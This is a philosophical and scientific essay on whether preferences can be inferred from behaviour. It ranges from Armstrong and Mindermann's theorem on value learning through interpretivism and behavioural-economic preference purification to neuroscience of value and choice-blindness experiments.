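Suppose the machine runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. The machine has pressed button 0 six times and button 1 four times. Armstrong describes three goals it might have had:

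- Its goal was to press button 0. It managed six presses out of ten, and X interfered with it, as coercive brain surgery might interfere with a person.
- Its goal was to press button 1. It managed only four, and X released it, as someone might be released from tiresome social obligations.
- Its goal was to press button 0 before X and button 1 afterwards. It succeeded on all ten turns, and X changed what it wanted.

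Running the machine again would not help us decide which goal it has, because each goal comes with an account of X that matches the program in every case.

One reader asked why we should think that the machine wants anything. A pen leaves marks on paper until someone clicks a button to retract its tip, and nobody wonders what the pen prefers. The machine doesn't seem to have preferences either. But Armstrong replied that many human values behave similarly, shifting with things that may or may not bear on what we value. He also had a better example, a chess program that tries to keep its bishops. Keeping them may be its goal, or its goal may be to win and its programmers may have overrated bishops. Unlike the pen, a chess program compares the outcomes of different moves, so it makes sense to ask what its goal is.

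### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the point. They model a person as having two parts. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which is higher the more she wants it. A planner, p, turns reward functions into behaviour, and it includes all her errors and biases as well as her skill. Her policy, π, is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if

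p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

Clara, for example, eats at a canteen that serves soup and cake. She has cake when she can see it and soup when the cake is out of sight. At least five descriptions of her preferences fit this behaviour.

| Clara is | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Take the cake if it is in sight; otherwise take the dish with the higher reward | Soup 1, cake 0 |
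| Contrary | Take the cake if it is in sight; otherwise take the dish with the lower reward | Soup −1, cake 0 |
| Automatic | Take the cake if it is in sight and soup if it isn't, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Faultless | Take the dish with the higher reward | 1 for cake when it is in sight and for soup when it isn't; 0 otherwise |
| Self-defeating | Take the dish with the lower reward | −1 for cake when it is in sight and for soup when it isn't; 0 otherwise |

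Most people would say that Clara is tempted. We get the opposite description by changing the sign of both the planner p and the reward function R. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The minus signs then cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R), and Clara eats the same lunches although her wants are reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three descriptions degenerate. If Clara is automatic, her planner contains the entire policy and she wants nothing. If she is faultless, she never makes a mistake, and her reward function contains the entire policy because it rewards her for whatever she does. If she is self-defeating, she always does what she wants least.

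How a friend could help Clara depends on which description is right. If she is tempted, the friend could help by hiding the cake. If she is contrary, the friend should leave it on the counter, and if she is faultless, hiding it makes no difference. Asking her won't show which description is right, because her answers are also part of her policy, and a planner that always defeats her wants could make her misreport them too.

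The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner ignores R and always produces π, which proves the theorem. Behaviour alone therefore leaves even the order of preferences open. This is much worse than the freedom to choose a utility function's zero point and unit, which leaves the order unchanged.

Someone ordering for Clara without knowing her reward function cannot avoid the risk of a large mistake. The worst possible mistake loses him 2, the distance from 1 to −1. If he always orders soup, he makes that mistake when soup is worth −1 and cake is worth 1. If he tosses a coin, he makes it half the time in that case, so his average loss is 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever policy we follow, we lose at least half of the maximum possible loss on some reward function.

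### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face similar choices. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists choose a simple one. So perhaps we should choose the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Starting from the simplest planner and reward function that fit Clara, we can get her policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. We then get automatic Clara by adding another short instruction, "follow this policy whatever the rewards", and setting all rewards to zero. Automatic Clara's description is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Similar steps produce faultless Clara and self-defeating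 Clara. Contrary Clara's description is about as long as tempted Clara's, because they differ only by two minus signs.

The proofs of these results assume that the programming language is reasonable, meaning that it can express the added instructions briefly. This assumption is necessary because someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stood for tempted Clara and every other description took a million pages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the instructions are so basic that any ordinary language should be able to express them briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help.

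They go on to conjecture that the description we would find sensible is considerably more complex than the simplest one, in which case a search for simplicity would reject it. One of their reasons is that a sensible description has to include many details about biases, such as why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, and change their minds depending on how someone puts the question, so any particular verdict contains information that the behaviour does not. They also point out that after thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from how they behave.

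These reasons are much weaker than the proofs. A sensible description of someone may be very long and still be the shortest way of producing her behaviour, since her behaviour is complicated too. The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but we could instead propose an empty starting point and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people would conclude from this that physicists can't be guided by simplicity. Armstrong has replied that physicists have a clear way of separating laws from initial conditions, whereas a sensible description of a person must also sort her habits into biases and tastes. He adds that it would be easy to rule out the three degenerate descriptions by name, but that others almost as bad would take their place.

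The result about contrary Clara does not depend on the conjecture. Tempted Clara's description might still be a few characters shorter, so a strict preference for brevity would favour it, but only because of the language used. If the language's basic instruction were to minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, contrary Clara's description could be shorter.

### The assumptions that have to be added

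Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. To infer what people want from how they behave, we need normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as rational or as a likely goal. For instance, we treat it as a mistake when someone's social security number affects what she will pay for chocolate, but not when its taste does. People often agree in such judgements, and the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some of these assumptions and did not learn them from observation alone.

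We rely on them even when we look at how someone reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think, given her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that she will probably lose. In this hand the two goals are opposites. Suppose we could read the procedure in her head and found a step that estimated her chances from the cards, followed by a rule to call if they were good. We would conclude that she wanted the money, but we would first have to know that the step was an estimate of her chances. Evidence from the brain needs the same kind of interpretation.

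Researchers who try to infer preferences from behaviour usually build such assumptions into a model of how people go wrong. In an early example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied a simulated walker looking for lunch, who passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café and goes in. The model divides the value of a meal by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience, so a nearby doughnut can outweigh a better meal further on. A naive walker does not foresee this temptation, whereas a sophisticated one does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model assigns an initial probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases, then updates these probabilities using the walker's route.

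In one test, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. Counting his choices would suggest that he preferred doughnuts, but the model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, because his detour on the second trip looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% of the judgements favoured the café. This is weak support for the model, since the margin of error was seven points and the judges may have been evenly divided. The model also reached an answer only because it was limited to a few kinds of planner, none of which aimed for the food it liked least.

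Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much it matters whether assumptions about bias are right. They used simulated people because a test on real ones would have required knowing their true preferences in advance, and any method of finding those out would itself have relied on such assumptions. Treating a simulated person with a systematic bias as merely erratic could be worse than not observing her at all. But when the observer knew the bias, it often made her preferences easier to infer. A driver who planned well ahead merged into traffic the same way however much she cared about speed, so watching her revealed almost nothing about which of four reward functions she had. A short-sighted driver swerved past the car in front only if she cared a lot about speed. Knowing the kind of bias without its exact strength was often enough to do better than treating people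 as erratic, but to benefit from the bias the observer needed a precise model of it.

A more recent proposal uses some of a person's wants to infer others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger near one, because he presumes that the stranger wants to stay healthy. Similarly, if Miriam counts having flu as −10 and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccine should be worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her. An observer can therefore extend a few known wants to situations that have never come up. But this method assumes that people's wants fit together as means and ends, and it would mislead us about anyone whose wants do not.

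### Interpretation as what makes it true

These researchers all use assumptions about rationality to discover preferences. Interpretivists think these assumptions are part of what it is to have a preference. On their view, a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation of that person attributes to them, and the best interpretation makes the person largely rational.

In Donald Davidson's version, an interpreter has to work out what someone believes, wants and means all at once. She can do this only by following a principle of charity, which means interpreting the other person as mostly reasonable by her own standards. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson argues that an attitude's place in a network of others makes it the attitude it is, so a creature whose responses formed no such network would have no attitudes at all. The interpreter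 has to rely on her own values, but as Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to the book, this would make the result subjective only if we had some other idea of what a person's desires are really like, and Davidson thinks we have none.

David Lewis, writing in 1974, imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out his beliefs and desires from them. Lewis required the answer to make sense of what Karl does and to give him beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone with his history. Lewis later ruled out certain basic wants, such as wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason. Daniel Dennett puts more weight on prediction. When we take what he calls the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything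 whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires. The method can work where a more detailed one would fail. Most of us could not predict a single move by the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but because we know he wants to win, we can predict that he will beat a beginner.

Interpretivists can easily dismiss contrary Clara and self-defeating Clara, because both descriptions make her needlessly irrational. Faultless Clara is harder to dismiss, because it would be the best of the five descriptions if the only aim were to make her as rational as possible. Lewis's limits on what people can want may not exclude it either, since it is hardly bizarre for the sight of cake to make someone want it. An interpreter would probably look at the rest of Clara's life. If she asks the staff to put the cake away, or regrets her lunch afterwards, we would say that she was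 tempted. But we would then be treating her requests and regrets as a better guide to what she wants than her lunches, which is another normative assumption. If nothing favours one description over the other, an interpretivist should say that there is no fact about which is right.

### How much inconsistency an interpretation can allow

Davidson requires rationality only on a large scale, and he knew that people act against their better judgement and deceive themselves. He explained such cases by dividing the mind into partly independent groups of beliefs and desires. Someone can hold two contradictory beliefs if she keeps them apart, although she can't accept the contradiction itself. A desire in one group can then cause a belief or an action in another without being a reason for it. John Heil objected that this picture is implausible and that other models explain irrationality without it.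 Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson on both points.

Neither Davidson nor Lewis says how much inconsistency would be too much, and there may be no exact limit. Davidson took an apparent cycle as a sign that we had misread someone, because he thought we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes. But Francene has such a background, and her cycle involves only three of her thousands of choices. She knows what the three cities are like, books flights to the ones she picks, and would rather visit any of them than have a toothache.

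*Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (Suppes, 1985) gives other reasons for thinking that Davidson asked too much. Suppes, who had run experiments on decision-making with Davidson, pointed out that few questions had been studied more thoroughly than whether preference is transitive. If a cycle could only ever show that we had misread someone, it is hard to see what those studies were investigating. He also objected to Davidson's view that only creatures with language have beliefs. Suppes argued that a child learning to crawl has beliefs about what she can safely try long before she has any concept of truth or error. If he is right, a creature can have some attitudes without the rich network that Davidson describes.

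Others are as strict as Davidson. Piper (2008) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that someone who chooses in a cycle has "no genuine preference at all" among the options. Her example is Horace, who compares F, G and H two at a time. He picks F over G, and then G over H. Piper observes that we don't conclude he has changed his mind about G, although he rejected it the first time and picked it the second. We assume that he remembers his earlier answer and will pick F over H. For Piper, having a genuine preference for F means applying the same rule on every occasion, and so choosing F each time. If Horace picks H over F instead, he has chosen each option once and rejected it once, and his choices express no such rule. She compares him to someone who asserts something and later denies it, and who therefore has no intelligible belief about it. Leonard Savage, one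 of the founders of modern decision theory, said much the same about himself. When he compared three such preferences of his own, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

The comparison with belief is open to question. Someone who both asserts and denies a claim contradicts herself directly. Francene doesn't, because she never picks New York over Los Angeles. Her preferences yield a contradiction only if we add that she ought to pick New York, and that is the transitivity requirement Piper's argument is meant to support. Her three preferences are more like the beliefs of a historian who believes every statement in her book but, knowing her limits, also believes that it contains a mistake. The historian's beliefs can't all be true, but she certainly has them.

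People who choose in cycles may also be following a rule. Piper describes a man, Rex, who does not remember his earlier comparisons and plausibly has not ranked anything. But Tversky's student, who chose by prize until the gambles were far apart and then by the chance of winning, could have remembered every answer and still chosen the same way. Baumann argues that such rules can even be rational, because the value of a large difference need not equal the sum of the values of the small differences that make it up.

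José Luis Bermúdez goes further and holds that someone can see such a conflict clearly without giving up any of the preferences involved. His example is Agamemnon, who would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than kill his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis means killing her. But Agamemnon may simply be torn, and Dohrn, in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, questions whether anyone has such preferences and whether they could be rational.

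Piper's argument does support a narrower conclusion, that Francene has no favourite among the three cities. She may still have a preference between New York and San Francisco. Piper also identifies a problem with charitable interpretation. An interpreter can always explain away a cycle by saying that the person's tastes changed between choices, but if he always does, the transitivity requirement would rule nothing out. Experimenters like Birnbaum avoid this by assuming that people's preferences don't change within a short session. The assumption is sensible, but the choices alone can't confirm it.

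### Whether there is a fact about what someone prefers

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, takes the theorem to show that a person's preferences are not a fact about the world. When we say that someone has certain preferences, we adopt an interpretation of her for some purpose. Dennett's purpose was to predict behaviour, whereas Armstrong's is to find out what would satisfy the person. An interpretation can serve one purpose without serving the other. The tempted and faultless descriptions of Clara predict the same lunches but imply different ways to help her.

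Armstrong thinks ordinary talk about preferences feels factual because evolution equipped us to understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. As a result, our interpretations of one another tend to agree and to predict behaviour well. A being without this ability might find these interpretations needlessly complicated, just as we now find Thor's anger a needlessly complicated explanation for lightning. A superintelligent machine could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's opinion it would not be wrong.

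A reader called Veedrac objected, in a comment on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that some preferences are plain facts. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and argued that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. The numbers in a reward function may be arbitrary, like those on a thermometer, but some things would still be hotter than others even on a scale that gave hotter things lower numbers. Armstrong replied that an outside observer with no human empathy would not find any particular set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to have them from our own point of view. Veedrac answered that preferring something, in the everyday sense, means liking it more, and that there is a fact about what a person likes.

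Veedrac is right that the theorem does not rule out facts about what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a person's policy is compatible with any reward function. To conclude that there is no such fact, we would also have to assume that nothing beyond her policy could determine what she wants. Mentalists reject that assumption because they think behaviour is only evidence of preferences. Interpretivists can also reject the conclusion by saying that facts about her preferences consist in the best interpretation of her, including its normative assumptions.

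But the thermometer comparison works only because we can tell which of two things is hotter without reading the scale, by checking which way heat flows between them. Veedrac needs a similar independent test for preferences, and proposes how much we like things. That is a fact about a person's mind, so this defence no longer relies on behaviour alone. It is also most convincing when a person likes one thing far more than another. Francene may like all three cities about equally, and then we could not use her feelings to decide which of her choices to discount.

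Charlie Steiner argues that what we want depends on which model of us is in use. A thermostat turns on the furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. In an ordinary house, we can usefully describe it as wanting the whole house to be warm. If someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does nothing about it, so it is better to say that it wants only the downstairs to be warm. As we allow for more unusual situations, our description gets closer to the wiring, until the word "want" adds nothing. Steiner thinks people are similar. In the environment where humans evolved, he would have looked like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If he is offered crisps, he eats those, so we say that he wants whatever tastes good. If he is injected with heroin, he will seek more of it, which we can predict better from his body chemistry than from his tastes. He argues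 that none of these descriptions is the one that captures what he truly wants.

This supports the view that Francene has preferences more than it supports the sceptic's view that she has none. "She prefers New York to San Francisco" describes her well when the only flights left are to those two cities, but it is unreliable when all three cities are available. Steiner's argument does not show that the description is false in the situations where it works.

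Unlike thermostats, people also have opinions about what they want. They can examine their desires, talk about them and try to change them, and any good model of a person has to include this. Steiner accepts that people want things in the ordinary sense, but he doubts that self-examination would pick out a single correct description of what they want, because he has several models of himself, all vague and fallible. Francene might think of herself one day as someone who travels for the food and the next day as someone who travels for the weather, and she would rank the cities differently under each description.

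## Whether there is a consistent preference inside the person

Francene could describe herself differently from day to day and still have one settled ranking of the cities. Perhaps distraction, temptation or a careless shortcut keeps her from following that ranking when she books a flight. If so, someone who knew how these errors affected her choices could work out the ranking from the flights she books.

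Some behaviour fits this picture well. In a test for young children called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. They want more treats, but the impulse to point at what they want gets in the way. Few observers would conclude that these children prefer two treats to five. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the test to argue that choices are a poor definition of what people value.

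### How economists purify preferences

Economists have traditionally judged whether a policy makes someone better off by asking whether she would choose its results. They can't do this when her choices conflict. If owning a mug doubles the price that people put on it, the owners may be asking too much or the others offering too little, and economists can't tell which from the prices alone.

Preference purification replaces a person's inconsistent choices with the consistent preferences that she supposedly has, or would have if she made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find this approach throughout behavioural welfare economics, the field that tries to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. The approach's most famous advocates are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass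 Sunstein. In *Nudge* (2008), they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

In some cases the approach is hard to fault. Energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely say that they would rather pay less, because the tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's opinion. There is no such ranking of mugs and money, or of apples and chocolate bars.

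Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method for harder cases. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once answered a survey about risky treatments but gave conflicting answers. The method assumes that a rational patient would maximise expected utility, and it corrects her answers to fit. A famous pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais illustrates the kind of conflict involved. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, this preference requires

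u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000),

and subtracting the last term from both sides gives

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

Someone who maximises expected utility must therefore prefer an 11% chance of $500,000 to a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many of the same people prefer the 10% chance.

Bleichrodt and colleagues rely on prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give probabilities more or less weight than they should. Going from a 99% chance to certainty matters more to most people than going from 10% to 11%, which explains Allais's pattern. The doctor would estimate these weights from the patient's answers, replace them with the actual probabilities, and work out what she would have chosen.

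Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient has made. She chooses as if she had false beliefs about the odds, but the survey told her the probabilities, and if we asked her how likely a 1% chance was, she would say 1%. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest description of what the doctor is doing. An economist whose model allows each job-seeker only one home address has to make a more or less arbitrary decision about people with two homes so that the model can run. A doctor could tidy up a patient's answers in the same way, without claiming to have found the preferences she had all along.

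### Joe in the cafeteria

Their main argument is about a man called Joe, who is choosing between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He takes whichever is at the front of the counter and would pay slightly extra for it. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's true preference. According to Thaler and Sunstein, she should work out what he would choose if his reasoning had no flaws.

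Infante and colleagues imagine a man they call SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory containing every published fact. In all other respects, including his feelings, he is the same as Joe. They ask whether SuperReasoner would also choose differently when someone moves the cake.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If Joe's concerns imply an answer, SuperReasoner will find it. But they may not, and then he can't find one, however much intelligence, memory and self-control he has. He concludes instead that neither dish is better, all things considered. He still feels Joe's pull towards whichever dish is at the front, and although he could resist it, he has no reason to. So he takes the cake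 on some days and the fruit on others, and neither choice is a mistake.

Even if a perfectly rational person must have a complete ranking, this would not help the manager find out what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner could meet the requirement by adopting a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and sticking to it, but it would then have made up a preference that Joe never had.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent", a part of Joe that has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Economists who purify preferences proceed as if people contained such an agent, though they don't believe this literally. Psychology gives little support to the idea. If cake at the front gets more of Joe's attention, and attention affects how much weight he gives to pleasure, that explains equally well why he takes the cake on some days and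 the fruit on others. Calling one of these choices an error adds nothing to the explanation. Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. The slow system may resemble the inner agent, but we have no reason to assume that it has a complete set of preferences of its own, because it probably evolved later, to help with problems that the fast system could not handle.

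### What defenders of purification can say

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, argued that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without imagining a rational agent inside him. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets, and he truly prefers fruit.

*‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, adds more detail about Joe. He also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked Joe which of these moods represents his true self, his answer might depend on whether he was at the mirror or in the cafeteria.

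This answers Hausman only if Joe's regrets go both ways, and some people's go only one way. A smoker may wish, both as she lights a cigarette and the next morning, that she didn't smoke, and it is reasonable to say that she would prefer to stop. The story of Joe therefore shows only that we can't always count on finding a consistent preference behind inconsistent choices.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why purified preferences are hard to define precisely. They are either real states of a person's mind or preferences that she would have under better conditions. If they are real, everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against a preference she already has. That would make people who follow Allais's pattern weak-willed, which they don't seem to be. If purified preferences are hypothetical, they may have little to do with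 what the person wants now. In Thoma's example, someone who knew everything in print would have no wish to read, but this tells us nothing about whether she would like a book today.

Thoma starts instead from desires for particular things, such as good health or a pleasant taste. On this view, Joe already has these desires, and a mistake is a choice that serves them badly. The economist Douglas Bernheim had taken a similar position. In an example from his *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and she takes the yellow one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. She has made a mistake by her own standards, and we can correct it without supposing that she ranks everything. Joe has made no such mistake, since he knows what cake is. Bernheim would accept both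 of Joe's choices and draw no conclusion about which dish is better for him.

Bernheim offers the best defence of behavioural welfare economics, and he gives up on finding a consistent preference inside the person. He calls "true preferences" fictions. At any moment, he writes, he might be worried about money, pleased with the wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but he does not add these up into one level of well-being unless something requires him to.

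Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification differently. He defines a person's purified preferences as those of an alternative version of her whose attitudes fit together and are otherwise as close as possible to her own. For example, she may intend to stay healthy and believe that this requires choosing the fruit, but still intend to have the cake. The smallest change that would make these attitudes fit together may be to give up her intention to have the cake. This definition doesn't require an inner agent, because it concerns how attitudes fit together, not the process that produced them. But the consistent preferences belong to the alternative version of her, who doesn't exist. Beck also acknowledges that several changes may be equally small. Francene could break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal would give her a different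 favourite city.

### The search for value in the brain

If a person's brain gave every option a number on a single scale and always picked the highest, the person would have a consistent preference. Francene's cycle would then have to come from noise or from changes in the numbers. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) calls such a scale a central assumption of economic models of choice, and describes the excitement when neuroscientists began to find brain activity that matched it.

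Much of this activity is in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets, and in neighbouring areas. The evidence from people comes mainly from brain scans. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), the same regions respond to sums of money, pleasant smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. When people traded money for a look at an attractive face, activity in one of these regions varied with the rate at which they exchanged one for the other.

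Recordings from monkeys are more precise. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded single neurons while they chose. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape juice is worth three times as much to it. The activity of some neurons rose with the value of one of the juices on offer. Other neurons followed the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others depended only on which juice it chose.

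These correlations did not show whether the cells affect the choice. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested this by passing a current through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys as they chose. The cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same increase in activity stands for a larger difference in value when the amounts of a juice vary widely. A weak current of 50 microamps should therefore add more to the value of the juice with the wider range, and the monkeys did choose that juice more often. Stronger currents disrupted both the valuing of the juices and the comparison between them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) then showed that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers. WashU Medicine, where the researchers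 worked, quotes Padoa-Schioppa as saying that people probably use the same circuit to choose a career or a spouse.

Results from other animals are mixed. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reports that switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the relative values of drinks erratic and the animals' choices more variable. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), rats chose between foods as before when researchers switched off the middle part of the region. The same laboratory had also found that switching off the outer part had no effect on these choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that several other brain regions also carry value signals, and that interfering with them influences decisions too.

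Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that any part of the brain routinely computes such values. A value in their sense is a number that belongs to the option itself, whatever the alternatives are, on a scale that covers every kind of good. People can often choose without one. Someone who is very thirsty will take an orange over a car, and someone who has to get across town will take the car, without working out what either is worth. A person using the priority heuristic compares two gambles on one feature, stops if the difference is decisive, and otherwise moves on to the next feature. This procedure reproduces Allais's pattern and several known cycles without using overall values. Hayden and Niv also point out that people are bad at comparing different kinds of good. For example, a shopper may spend minutes choosing a tin of tuna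 to save less money than she earns in that time.

Hayden and Niv doubt the neural evidence partly because cell activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention or vigor. Animals pay more attention to a better drink and move more vigorously to get it. They also worry that explaining choices by values is circular. If an apple's value can differ depending on whether it comes before or after an orange, we can explain any choice by the values that supposedly held at that moment, and the explanation adds nothing to a record of the choices. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals instead learn directly which action to take, much as a billiards player learns to make a shot without doing any geometry.

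The stimulation experiments are strong evidence against the broadest version of this view, because when the researchers changed the supposed values, the choices changed as predicted. But Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, and a monkey that spends its days choosing between varying amounts of two juices would need to.

Even a confirmed value signal would do little to help purify preferences. Researchers find these cells by inferring from the monkey's choices how much it values each juice, then looking for activity that matches. This method could not reveal that the monkey really preferred the other juice. The signal also seems to help produce the actual choice. If Joe has such a signal for cake, it may well be stronger when the cake is at the front of the counter.

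### Preferences made on demand

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who discovered preference reversals, came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for one. On this view, pricing a bet and choosing between bets are different tasks, and people doing either one are not reporting a preference they already had.

In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic showed how much people's stated preferences can depend on the task. They described two road-safety programmes in a country where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. One would reduce the deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one of the costs missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally good.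 Someone who says that the more effective programme would be as good as the other at $40 million must think it worse at $55 million. Only 4% gave answers that favoured the more effective programme. People who choose between the programmes seem to decide by what matters most, which is lives, whereas people who fill in a cost have to weigh lives against money.

Even if people construct their preferences when asked, there may still be something for them to find. Most people have to work out 17 times 24, but the answer is 408 however they do it. The economist Charles Plott thinks that preferences are somewhat similar, and that people discover them through practice and good incentives. But reasonable ways of eliciting a preference can give opposite answers. If someone got 408 on paper and 350 in their head, we would know how to find the mistake. When someone's choice between the road-safety programmes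 conflicts with the number they filled in, no one has a procedure for checking which was the mistake.

People may not notice if their preference changes. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which of the two they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and about a quarter counting those they later claimed to have suspected. In the other swaps, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, with about as much detail and confidence as they explained their real choices. One man said that he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

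The researchers called this choice blindness, and they have since found it outside the laboratory. In 2010 they swapped the jams and teas that 180 supermarket customers had chosen, and the customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012 they gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral issues and secretly reversed two of the statements after they had answered. When asked to explain their positions, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements. But the effect depends on how people think about their choice. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013. For some choices, an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided, and they detected 80% of those swaps.

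Someone who shows choice blindness may still have had a real preference for the face she originally chose. She may have chosen it for good reasons and then forgotten which one it was, especially if she liked both. But choice blindness casts doubt on attempts to find hidden preferences by asking people to explain themselves, as Hausman does when he relies on Joe's account of what matters to him. The explanation can also affect later choices. In a 2014 experiment, people who had received the wrong face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

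### Several parts, each consistent

A person might also be inconsistent because she has several consistent preferences at once. The mathematician Kenneth May tested this idea in 1954 by asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
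| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Suppose part of a student cares only about intelligence, part only about looks and part only about money. Each part has a consistent ranking. If the student goes with the majority of the parts, X beats Y on intelligence and money, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and money. Guala's car buyer and hiring committee ended up in the same kind of cycle.

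Seventeen of the 62 students chose in this cycle, and none chose in the opposite one. Another 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence, and 12 ranked them by looks. A majority vote among the criteria could explain the cycles, but the experiment doesn't show that the students were using one, because May asked about each pair only once. The students chose X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. If each student's three answers had been unrelated to one another, there would still have been about 19 cycles in May's direction (39/62 × 57/62 × 33/62 × 62) and about one in the other.

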